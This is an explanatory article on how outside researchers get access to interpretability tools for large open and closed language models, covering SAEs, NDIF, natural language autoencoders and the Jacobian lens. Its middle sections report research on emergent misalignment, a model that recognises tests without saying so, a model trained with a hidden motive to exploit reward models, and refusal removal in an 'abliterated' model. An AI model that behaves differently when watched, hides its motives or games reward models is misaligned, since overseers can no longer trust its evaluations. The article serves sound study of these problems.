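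These figures cover only the final pass through the text, not preparing it, storing 33 terabytes of data, training the SAE, failed attempts or the engineers' time. Goodfire says a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. At the lower H100 price, that would have cost about $37,000 if it used all ten machines.

Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so saving activations from all of them for the same text would take about 2 petabytes. One pass through the text could in principle supply activations for every layer, but researchers would still have to move the data and train 61 SAEs.

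Goodfire used its SAE to steer Kimi's written reasoning by turning latents up or down while Kimi was still working on an answer. It showed examples but gave no reconstruction error or comparison with prompting, so the SAE's quality is hard to judge. Goodfire did not announce a release of the SAE. In September 2026, its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, offered six downloads, including the SAEs for R1 and Llama but none for Kimi. Neuronpedia listed no Kimi SAEs in late November. Outsiders can download Kimi and repeat the work, which they could never do with Claude 3 Sonnet, but they can't check Goodfire's latents directly.

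### What academic groups have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for several days. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Forty-one per cent said their institution's cluster did not support jobs spread over several machines, and one respondent complained that this made it hard to fit any model above 7 billion parameters.

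At Goodfire's speed, one machine with eight GPUs would need about two and a half days to collect Goodfire's activations, so the best-equipped respondents could in theory have done it. It would probably have taken them longer because their GPUs were mostly A100s or weaker models, and they would also have needed the storage and a modified server.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it in April 2024 through Twitter, academic Slack channels and word of mouth. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relied on it in November 2026. Newer evidence comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the largest GPU set-up reported in each paper at three leading language technology conferences. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number, 35.9 per cent used one or two GPUs and 11.7 per cent used nine or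 more. The A100, first sold in 2020, was still the most common type. About half of that year's papers gave no usable figure, and the data include papers from companies, which tended to report more hardware.

At a workshop described in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, reported that each researcher had roughly one 48-gigabyte GPU for early experiments and shared a handful of eight-A100 machines for larger ones. At two bytes per parameter, a 48-gigabyte GPU can hold a model of at most 24 billion parameters, which leaves no memory for activations.

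Individuals can do useful work within these limits. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes training an SAE with 16,384 latents on one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model. The job took about four hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, but used only 50 million tokens, a sixtieth of Goodfire's total for Kimi. By late November 2026, Neuronpedia also listed SAEs by individual researchers for Gemma 4 models and Ai2's Olmo 3 32B.

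### Remote access to large models

Bau's group also built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs open-weight models on shared hardware so that researchers can experiment on models too large for their own machines. NDIF is based at Northeastern and funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write their experiments with nnsight, a free Python library from the same team.

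In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the user sets three neurons to 10 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and gives the prompt "The truth is the". The change makes Llama produce "lie" instead of "truth". nnsight can load Llama and run this experiment on the researcher's own computer or, with one extra setting, send it to NDIF.

To run an experiment on NDIF, nnsight reads the user's code and builds an intervention graph, which is a list of operations and the links between them. The graph specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them and which ones to overwrite. NDIF receives this graph as a small file and passes it to the GPUs that hold the model, so the user's computer never runs the model. When a model is spread over several GPUs, each one gets the whole graph but handles only its own share of the weights. The GPUs run the prompt, make the requested changes along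 the way, and send back only the values the user asked to save.

Many people can share one loaded copy of a model this way. On an ordinary university cluster, each group reserves its own GPUs and loads its own copy, even for an experiment that takes less than a second. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, splits a model among volunteers' computers and is slow because it has to send activations between them over the internet.

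In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and 24 older A40s split evenly across six others. It described Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". The eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for either of the two largest models but not both, which may explain why neither was hot. Users can also ask NDIF to load other models. NDIF (2025) first offered this option to a small group of applicants. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of the publicly funded hardware need a US affiliation or collaborator, while anyone can run nnsight on their own machines.

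NDIF makes Goodfire's SAEs for R1 more useful. A researcher could request R1's layer-37 activations on a few prompts, run the SAE on a local GPU, and then send NDIF a graph that strengthens one latent. A shared service is poorly suited to training a new SAE, because even at Goodfire's speed, processing 3 billion tokens would occupy NDIF's only H200 machine for two and a half days, and the activations would then have to be stored somewhere.

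### Kimi K3 and the supply of open weights

The largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters until July 2026, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion (Prothom Alo, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*). Moonshot then trained K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a 3-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot opened it to paying users on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

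*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on an index that combines several benchmarks. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and that of the first public closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
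| DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, including the 29 days since its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on this index, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both estimates count only released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

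The supply of open models this large depends on a few companies' decisions. When Alibaba introduced an early version of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max in July, it had only promised to release the weights. Moonshot did not disclose K3's training data or methods at launch.

K3 is hard to study because of its architecture as well as its size. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that three in four of its attention layers keep a fixed-size memory and update it as they process text, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Attention patterns, which researchers used to identify name movers and induction heads, don't exist in the usual form in these layers.

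K3 also changes the residual stream. It groups its layers, and each layer applies its own weights to the outputs of earlier groups, rather than adding every block's output equally. Researchers can still train an SAE on the vector that reaches a given layer. But that vector is no longer a plain sum of everything before it, so tools that trace circuits through that sum would need changes.

Memory is a more immediate problem. Even at four bits per weight, K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is more than NDIF's H200 machine can hold. The weights alone would fill eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, and saving activations would require additional memory.

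### The largest models outsiders could study

The next table compares the models outsiders could download with those that had public SAEs or transcoders. The weights column lists only models that were among the best open models when they came out.

| Date | Weights | SAE for at least one layer | Dictionaries for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Gemma 2, 27 billion (three layers) | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
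| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion (one layer) | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion (one layer) | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion (one layer) | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
| Early July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion (one layer) | Qwen3.5, 35 billion |
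| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 trillion | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion (one layer) | Qwen3.5, 35 billion |

For a short time in 2025, the largest leading open model had a public SAE. Since then, leading open models have grown more than fourfold, while the size of the largest model with a public SAE has not changed. An SAE for a larger model may exist that neither Goodfire nor Neuronpedia lists. Full coverage grew about fourfold over the whole period, but every model in the last column got its SAEs from the company that trained it.

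Total parameter counts overstate some of these differences because every model after Llama 3.1 in the weights column is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. K3 uses an estimated 50 billion parameters per token, about an eighth of what Llama 3.1 405B uses, so processing a given text with K3 should take less computation. The researcher still has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory.

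## How research on closed models reaches outsiders

Outside researchers can study a trillion-parameter open model if they have enough money or time on a shared machine, but neither gives them access to the internals of a closed one. They know only what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about the internals of Claude and GPT, and to check a result they have to repeat the method on a model they can download. They have done so with OpenAI's persona features, published in 2025, and with two methods that Anthropic published in 2026, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

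### Persona features in GPT-4o and in open models

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. They could produce the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they couldn't see what had changed inside the model.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), OpenAI researchers compared the activity of SAE latents before and after fine-tuning. They found that a set of "misaligned persona" latents became more active in the misaligned models, and that a latent for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly. OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning and in models without safety training, so the effect does not depend on one kind of training.

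OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents at the other end of the ranking. The researchers strengthened these latents one at a time and found several that made misaligned models behave normally again. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken some helpful features as well as strengthen hostile ones.

In May 2025, as a fellow in an Anthropic research programme, Andy Arditi looked for persona features in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Arditi stopped after learning of OpenAI's similar results. The SAEs appeared on Neuronpedia in September.

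Arditi made both models misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. For each layer, Arditi averaged the activations just before an answer in the original and fine-tuned models, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and picked the 200 latents whose directions best matched the difference. Arditi then steered the model with each one and measured its preference for the misaligned answer on 32 two-choice questions to see which of these latents affected behaviour.

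The latents that contributed to misaligned answers included ones for fictional villains, cruelty, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. Removing ten of them from a single layer made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them. This result supports OpenAI's main claim in models small enough for one GPU.

Many of the same latents also became stronger, though less so, when Arditi fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, so part of the change may come from fine-tuning of any kind. SAEs trained on web text revealed far fewer relevant latents than SAEs trained on chat, which fits Goodfire's earlier warning about studying chat models with SAEs trained on ordinary text.

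Outsiders still cannot check how well the "toxic persona" label fits OpenAI's own latent, or repeat the follow-up on the model where OpenAI found the effect.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE gives researchers a list of latents that they still have to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, described a method that translates an activation directly into a few short paragraphs. Kantamneni, who had led the outside study of SAE probes on Gemma, by then worked at Anthropic.

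A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt in which an activation replaces the vector of one token, and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If the text has captured what the activation contains, the two vectors should be close. Training minimises

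L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length one, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor makes from it. The researchers report the share of the variance that the reconstruction explains:

variance explained = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average activation h̄ scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

Before training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated passages and describe what a language model would be tracking at the point where each one stopped. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent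 of the variance in the activations.

Reinforcement learning then improved the explanations. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser writes two explanations. If the reconstructor turns the first into (0.6, 0.6) and the second into (1, 0), the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.80, so training makes explanations like the first more likely. The reconstructor also learns to map each text more accurately to its activation. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

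This procedure rewards text that the reconstructor can use, whether or not it is true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

False statements are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check claims about the text against the original, but they had no such check for claims about what Claude was planning or suspected.

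### What the method added to an audit of Claude

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When Claude answered one prompt in Russian, the NLA explanations had referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which could have suggested the language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

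In another test, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

The researchers also looked for signs that Claude recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each, and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude's written output never mentioned being tested. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

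The measure also changed in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered Claude towards or away from representations of being tested. They warn against interpreting the percentages as Claude's degree of belief. On a test that tempts Claude to commit blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than simply reading Claude's reasoning did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage.

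Finally, the researchers had AI agents look for a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version exploited known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Agents with an NLA could discover the motive without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, though. Anthropic trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research had found a relevant feature, and the output of NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about the model might have chosen the wrong layer.

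### The open versions of the NLA

Anthropic published its training code and several trained NLAs with the paper. The download page, *NLA Models*, lists versions for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, each at one layer. For Llama, the verbaliser has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor 47 billion, so together they are larger than Llama itself. Neuronpedia runs the NLAs for Llama and the larger Gemma, and lets each user request explanations for up to 1,920 tokens an hour.

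Training an NLA is also expensive. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,600, not counting the initial fine-tuning and any failed attempts.

Andy Xu trained a much smaller NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not reproduce one of Anthropic's examples with it. In that example, explanations of Opus 4.6's activations included a rhyme before Claude had written the line. The Qwen model's size is one possible reason for the failure. Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method before Anthropic published, so coming up with the idea did not require access to Claude.

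Outsiders can therefore study how reliable NLAs are in general, but they cannot repeat the audit because they have neither Claude's activations nor the training data in which Anthropic found the faulty examples. Sometimes they cannot reproduce the behaviour either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number, and the explanations mentioned the reward although the answer did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this experiment does not seem to work through the public version of Claude, because the behaviour is sensitive to how the model samples its text.

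### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a less compute-intensive way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) used it to study mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Suppose that raising one entry of the residual stream by 0.01 raises an entry of the final layer's stream by 0.02 on one prompt and by 0.04 on another. The slopes are 2 and 4, and the lens stores their average, 3. It stores one such number for every pair of entries:

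J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers many token positions t, the same and later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h_ℓ from layer ℓ, researchers skip all the later layers and use this table instead:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's matrix for turning the final stream into a score for every token, norm is the usual rescaling applied before W_U, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to h_ℓ. It works only if middle layers use the same directions for words as the last layer, and its output for early layers is often unreadable.

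Averaging over prompts helps separate a direction's general meaning from its role in a particular sentence. Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing any reasoning, and the lens ranked "spiders" first at a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace, a mechanism proposed in neuroscience that makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. When they suppressed the representations, Claude could still write fluently but had difficulty with complex reasoning. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

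They also used the lens in safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens when Claude was in a staged scenario, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that Claude had not otherwise shown. The lens is limited because each entry corresponds to a single token, and many concepts need more than one.

### Tests of the lens on open models

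Anthropic sent a draft of its global workspace paper to Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, and asked for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports that he and two junior researchers tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 short prompts instead of 1,000, after Anthropic's tests had shown that ten were almost as good.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
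|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about something | Moderate success |
| Representing a word across languages | Reproduced |
| Recognising misspelled words | Reproduced |
| Recalling facts in several steps | Unclear |
| Planning a rhyme | Not reproduced |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The result is unclear for questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. In Claude, replacing the intermediate concept (France) worked better in the middle layers than replacing the answer (Paris), which suggests that Claude identified the country first. In Qwen, replacing the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, and that the two failures may be due to experimental mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities. Because Qwen is a different model, a failure there cannot show that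 the result for Claude is wrong.

Nanda accepted the paper's central claim but was less convinced by the intervention on signs of being tested. Removing the direction for a word like "fake" also makes Claude less likely to write that word, and what Claude writes affects what it does next. The change in behaviour might come from this effect on its writing rather than from a change in what Claude had recognised.

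Nanda's team also found that several Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and isolated lines of verse. Suppressing them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. These new results are preliminary, and outsiders could make the discovery only because Qwen's vocabulary happens to contain whole Chinese phrases as single tokens.

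Elie Bakouch, who is not a specialist in the field, produced *J-space, open models* by discussing ideas with a Claude model and then letting it run six experiments almost autonomously on a computing cluster. The model also wrote most of the article. Bakouch describes the whole project, apart from a personal note, as "vibe coded".

One experiment tested how long a change at one layer keeps affecting the output. If the middle layers retain information, a change there should matter for many tokens. On 128-token passages, the effect in a Qwen model seemed to level off, and at 96 tokens it was still 56 per cent as strong as at 12 tokens. Bakouch's agent then repeated the measurement on 4,096-token passages, and the figure fell to 26 per cent. The effect kept shrinking with distance, so most of the apparent plateau was due to the short passages.

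A sharp drop in reach near the end of the middle layers still appeared in the longer test. The agent also found, without being told where to look, that the layers group into early, middle and late blocks, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of Claude. Nanda's map of Qwen was less tidy, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. The agent's experiments were quick and directed by a non-specialist, but Bakouch published the data, so others can check them.

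The lens spread quickly because it takes little compute and needs no dictionary. Anthropic released reference code, and Neuronpedia soon offered ready-made lenses for 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models, the largest with about 280 billion parameters. For one of them, it also provides a version that, unlike the original lens, can name phrases such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

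*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* extends this work to an open-weight model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters. Fitting the lens took about 18.6 hours on each of two machines with eight H200s, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. That is less computing time than Goodfire estimated for collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, even though the lens covers 65 layers. The Thinking Machines model is also larger than DeepSeek R1, the largest model with a public SAE, but the lens uses a vocabulary of tokens rather than one learned from the activations.

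Open checkpoints also let outsiders study how a model changes during training. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* measures the lens at 24 points in the training of a fully open model. Anthropic compared a finished Claude model with its base version, but outsiders could not have traced the stages in between from a published paper.

### How long outsiders waited

The table compares each model's release with the publication of research on its internals. It includes the 2024 SAEs and Anthropic's circuit tracing. The last column gives the first version that outsiders could run on an open model.

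| Research | Closed model and release | Published | Delay | What the company released | First open version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet, March 2024 | May 2024 | 11 weeks | Paper and examples | Already existed, on Pythia (2023) |
| OpenAI's SAEs | GPT-4, March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months | Paper, code, examples and SAEs for GPT-2 | Same month |
| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Papers, then code | May 2025 |
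| Persona features | GPT-4o, May 2024 | June 2025 | 13 months | Paper | September 2025 |
| NLAs | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Paper, code and NLAs for open models | Same month |
| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | July 2026 | 9 months | Paper and code | Same month |

Outsiders waited two months for Anthropic's circuit tracer, but its 2026 methods were available for open models immediately. Across six cases, the delay between a model's release and publication shows no clear trend.

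These figures do not measure how far ahead the companies are. Researchers inside a company can study a model before its release, and they may use a method for months before describing it. Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6, so it had a working version at least three months before the paper appeared. Companies also never publish some of their work, so outsiders cannot know the true delay.

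Company teams sometimes run their experiments on open models. Anthropic demonstrated persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil", on Qwen2.5 7B and a Llama model. Anyone can download those models and repeat the experiments on the same weights, which is a stronger check than trying the method on a different model. However, outsiders cannot learn this way whether the result also holds in Claude.

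### What outside papers establish about closed models

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue from the Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw and other institutions, gives a rough picture of what research papers report about existing models. It contains 1,026 findings from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The catalogue classes a finding as interventional if researchers deliberately changed something in a model, and as correlational if they only measured and compared. Correlational findings were the most common for both open and closed models, and closed models had almost no interventional findings.

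This is partly true by definition, since outsiders cannot change a closed model's activations. The catalogue also excludes claims about models that a paper's own authors trained, so it would leave out Anthropic's experiments on Claude. The near-absence is only in what outsiders have established.

*Modelpedia* ranked papers by keywords in their abstracts and reviews, including "activation patching" and the names of popular models, and processed only about the top 15 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, then extracted the findings and classified the evidence. Claude Opus 5 checked the entries and confirmed every finding, although it disagreed with the main measurement in about a fifth of them. Because Claude rejected no findings, its check provides little information about the error rate, and it could not reveal findings that Qwen missed. *Modelpedia* also records what papers claim without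 judging whether their methods were sound.

### Arguments over access

Anthropic cited safety and competition when it kept Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary. The safety argument is strongest for the weights. A company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove a model's safeguards. *jspace lenses*, a collection of lenses for five open models, includes one for an "abliterated" copy of Gemma 4, meaning one altered to stop refusing requests. The weights are also the company's product, and a competitor who had them could offer the same model without paying to train it.

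An SAE is of little use without the model's activations, but publishing one could still reveal the width of the residual stream, which hints at the model's size, and show which concepts the model separates. If the weights ever leaked, the SAE would also help attackers find features to manipulate, like the scam-email latent that overrode a refusal in Claude. An NLA is harder to share safely than an SAE because its verbaliser is a fine-tuned copy of the whole model. Publishing Claude's NLA would therefore mean publishing a version of Claude.

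Anthropic's own results give auditors a strong argument for access. In seven evaluations of Opus 4.6, the NLA detected signs of test recognition that never appeared in the model's written output. An outside evaluator who saw only the text would have had no hint that Claude might be behaving differently because it was being tested. Only employees of the company about to sell the model could investigate further. Academics have a related interest in testing the labels given to latents, as in the dispute over what weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent mean.

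A company could meet these needs without publishing everything by running evaluators' experiments on its own machines, as NDIF does for open models. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did this. Raw activations would give a competitor more to copy than text does, but the company could limit the number of requests or return only the lens's word lists. Evaluators would still have to trust that the company ran the experiment on the model it sells.

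Anthropic gave more limited access in these cases. Nanda received a draft of the workspace paper, and Nanda's team ran its experiments on Qwen. Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA as an Anthropic fellow, so outsiders can get access by joining a company's programme, although the fellows Arditi, Hanna and Piotrowski all published experiments on open models.

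## Whether neurons make dictionaries unnecessary

By the end of 2026, no public set of dictionaries covered every layer of a model above 35 billion parameters. Neurons, however, are part of the model, so anyone who downloads the weights already has them. If researchers could read neurons directly, they could start work on a new model the day it came out, without training SAEs or waiting for a company to release them. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that this is possible, at least in recent models. Some of them worked at Goodfire, which had trained several large SAEs.

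### The old evidence for superposition

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, published the argument in October as an informal essay and working hypothesis. In it, Cammarata disputes evidence from earlier work with Chris Olah. In 2019, the two found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons that responded to dogs. They concluded that the network had stored the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The two researchers published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no example from anyone else.

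InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Designers have since improved image models to help their deep layers learn. In a model with those improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had more general neurons, so one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This result is better evidence than the reinterpretation of one old circuit, although "easy to interpret" is a loose standard.

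Results from AlexNet, another old image model, seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the principal components of its activations. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its neurons could be messy for the reasons Cammarata gives.

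For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B. The audits separately count the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, called poles, which can respond to different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI's project on GPT-2 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The three studies used different models, tools and standards, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

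The 90 per cent also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these jobs unrelated. But a researcher who accepts any chain of associations could connect almost any two concepts. Researchers can test this idea with checkpoints, which can show whether a neuron grew from one case to the next.

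Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper. That paper mainly studies a model with 35 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as K3, so its measurements give little support to the claim about trillion-parameter models.

### How a SwiGLU neuron works

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Tigges had earlier led the study of circuits in the Pythia models.

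Neurons in Qwen and Llama models are more complicated than those in GPT-2. Each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream h, in a design called SwiGLU:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

contribution to the stream = a × w

The vectors g, u and w are fixed weights. The first factor works as a gate because SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second factor sets the sign and helps set the size.

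| g · h | u · h | Activation a | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds w strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts w strongly |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost none |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | Almost none |

The same neuron can therefore push the model in two opposite directions, which is why Cammarata counts its poles separately.

The output of a dense MLP block is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a graph built from all the neurons would not need the error nodes that transcoders require. But there are far too many neurons to examine unless most of them can be ignored.

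### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

Tigges and colleagues tested this by removing weak activations. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 per cent.

For a model with a loss of 2, that rise would be 0.058, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6 per cent on average. The rise may matter more than it seems, because even a small increase in loss can be equivalent to training the model much less, as with GPT-4's SAE.

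The count of 320 neurons also excludes the model's shared expert, which runs on every token alongside the experts chosen for that token. The test left the shared expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a later analysis, calculated that the test kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. When the analysis ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. That is still a small minority, but it is one and a half times the headline figure.

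### Testing descriptions of neurons

A neuron that matters only occasionally could still do something different each time. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes", each representing one function. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

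AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron activates in a passage | 95 per cent accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token | Restored 73 per cent of the damage from removing it | The most damage the test could restore |
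| Write text that activates it | Stronger activations than any seen before | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text. A description as broad as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text, but not from passages about Utah. A test with decoys, as in AxBench, would be harder.

The simulation test is more demanding because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates, and the predictions then have to work when used inside the model. But the test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range, and that descriptions of the neurons are more precise there. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

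### What a neuron adds to the model's output

In two posts from the Anthropic Fellows programme on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, rather than only at the text that activates it. They used the Jacobian lens to turn each neuron's output vector into a list of words.

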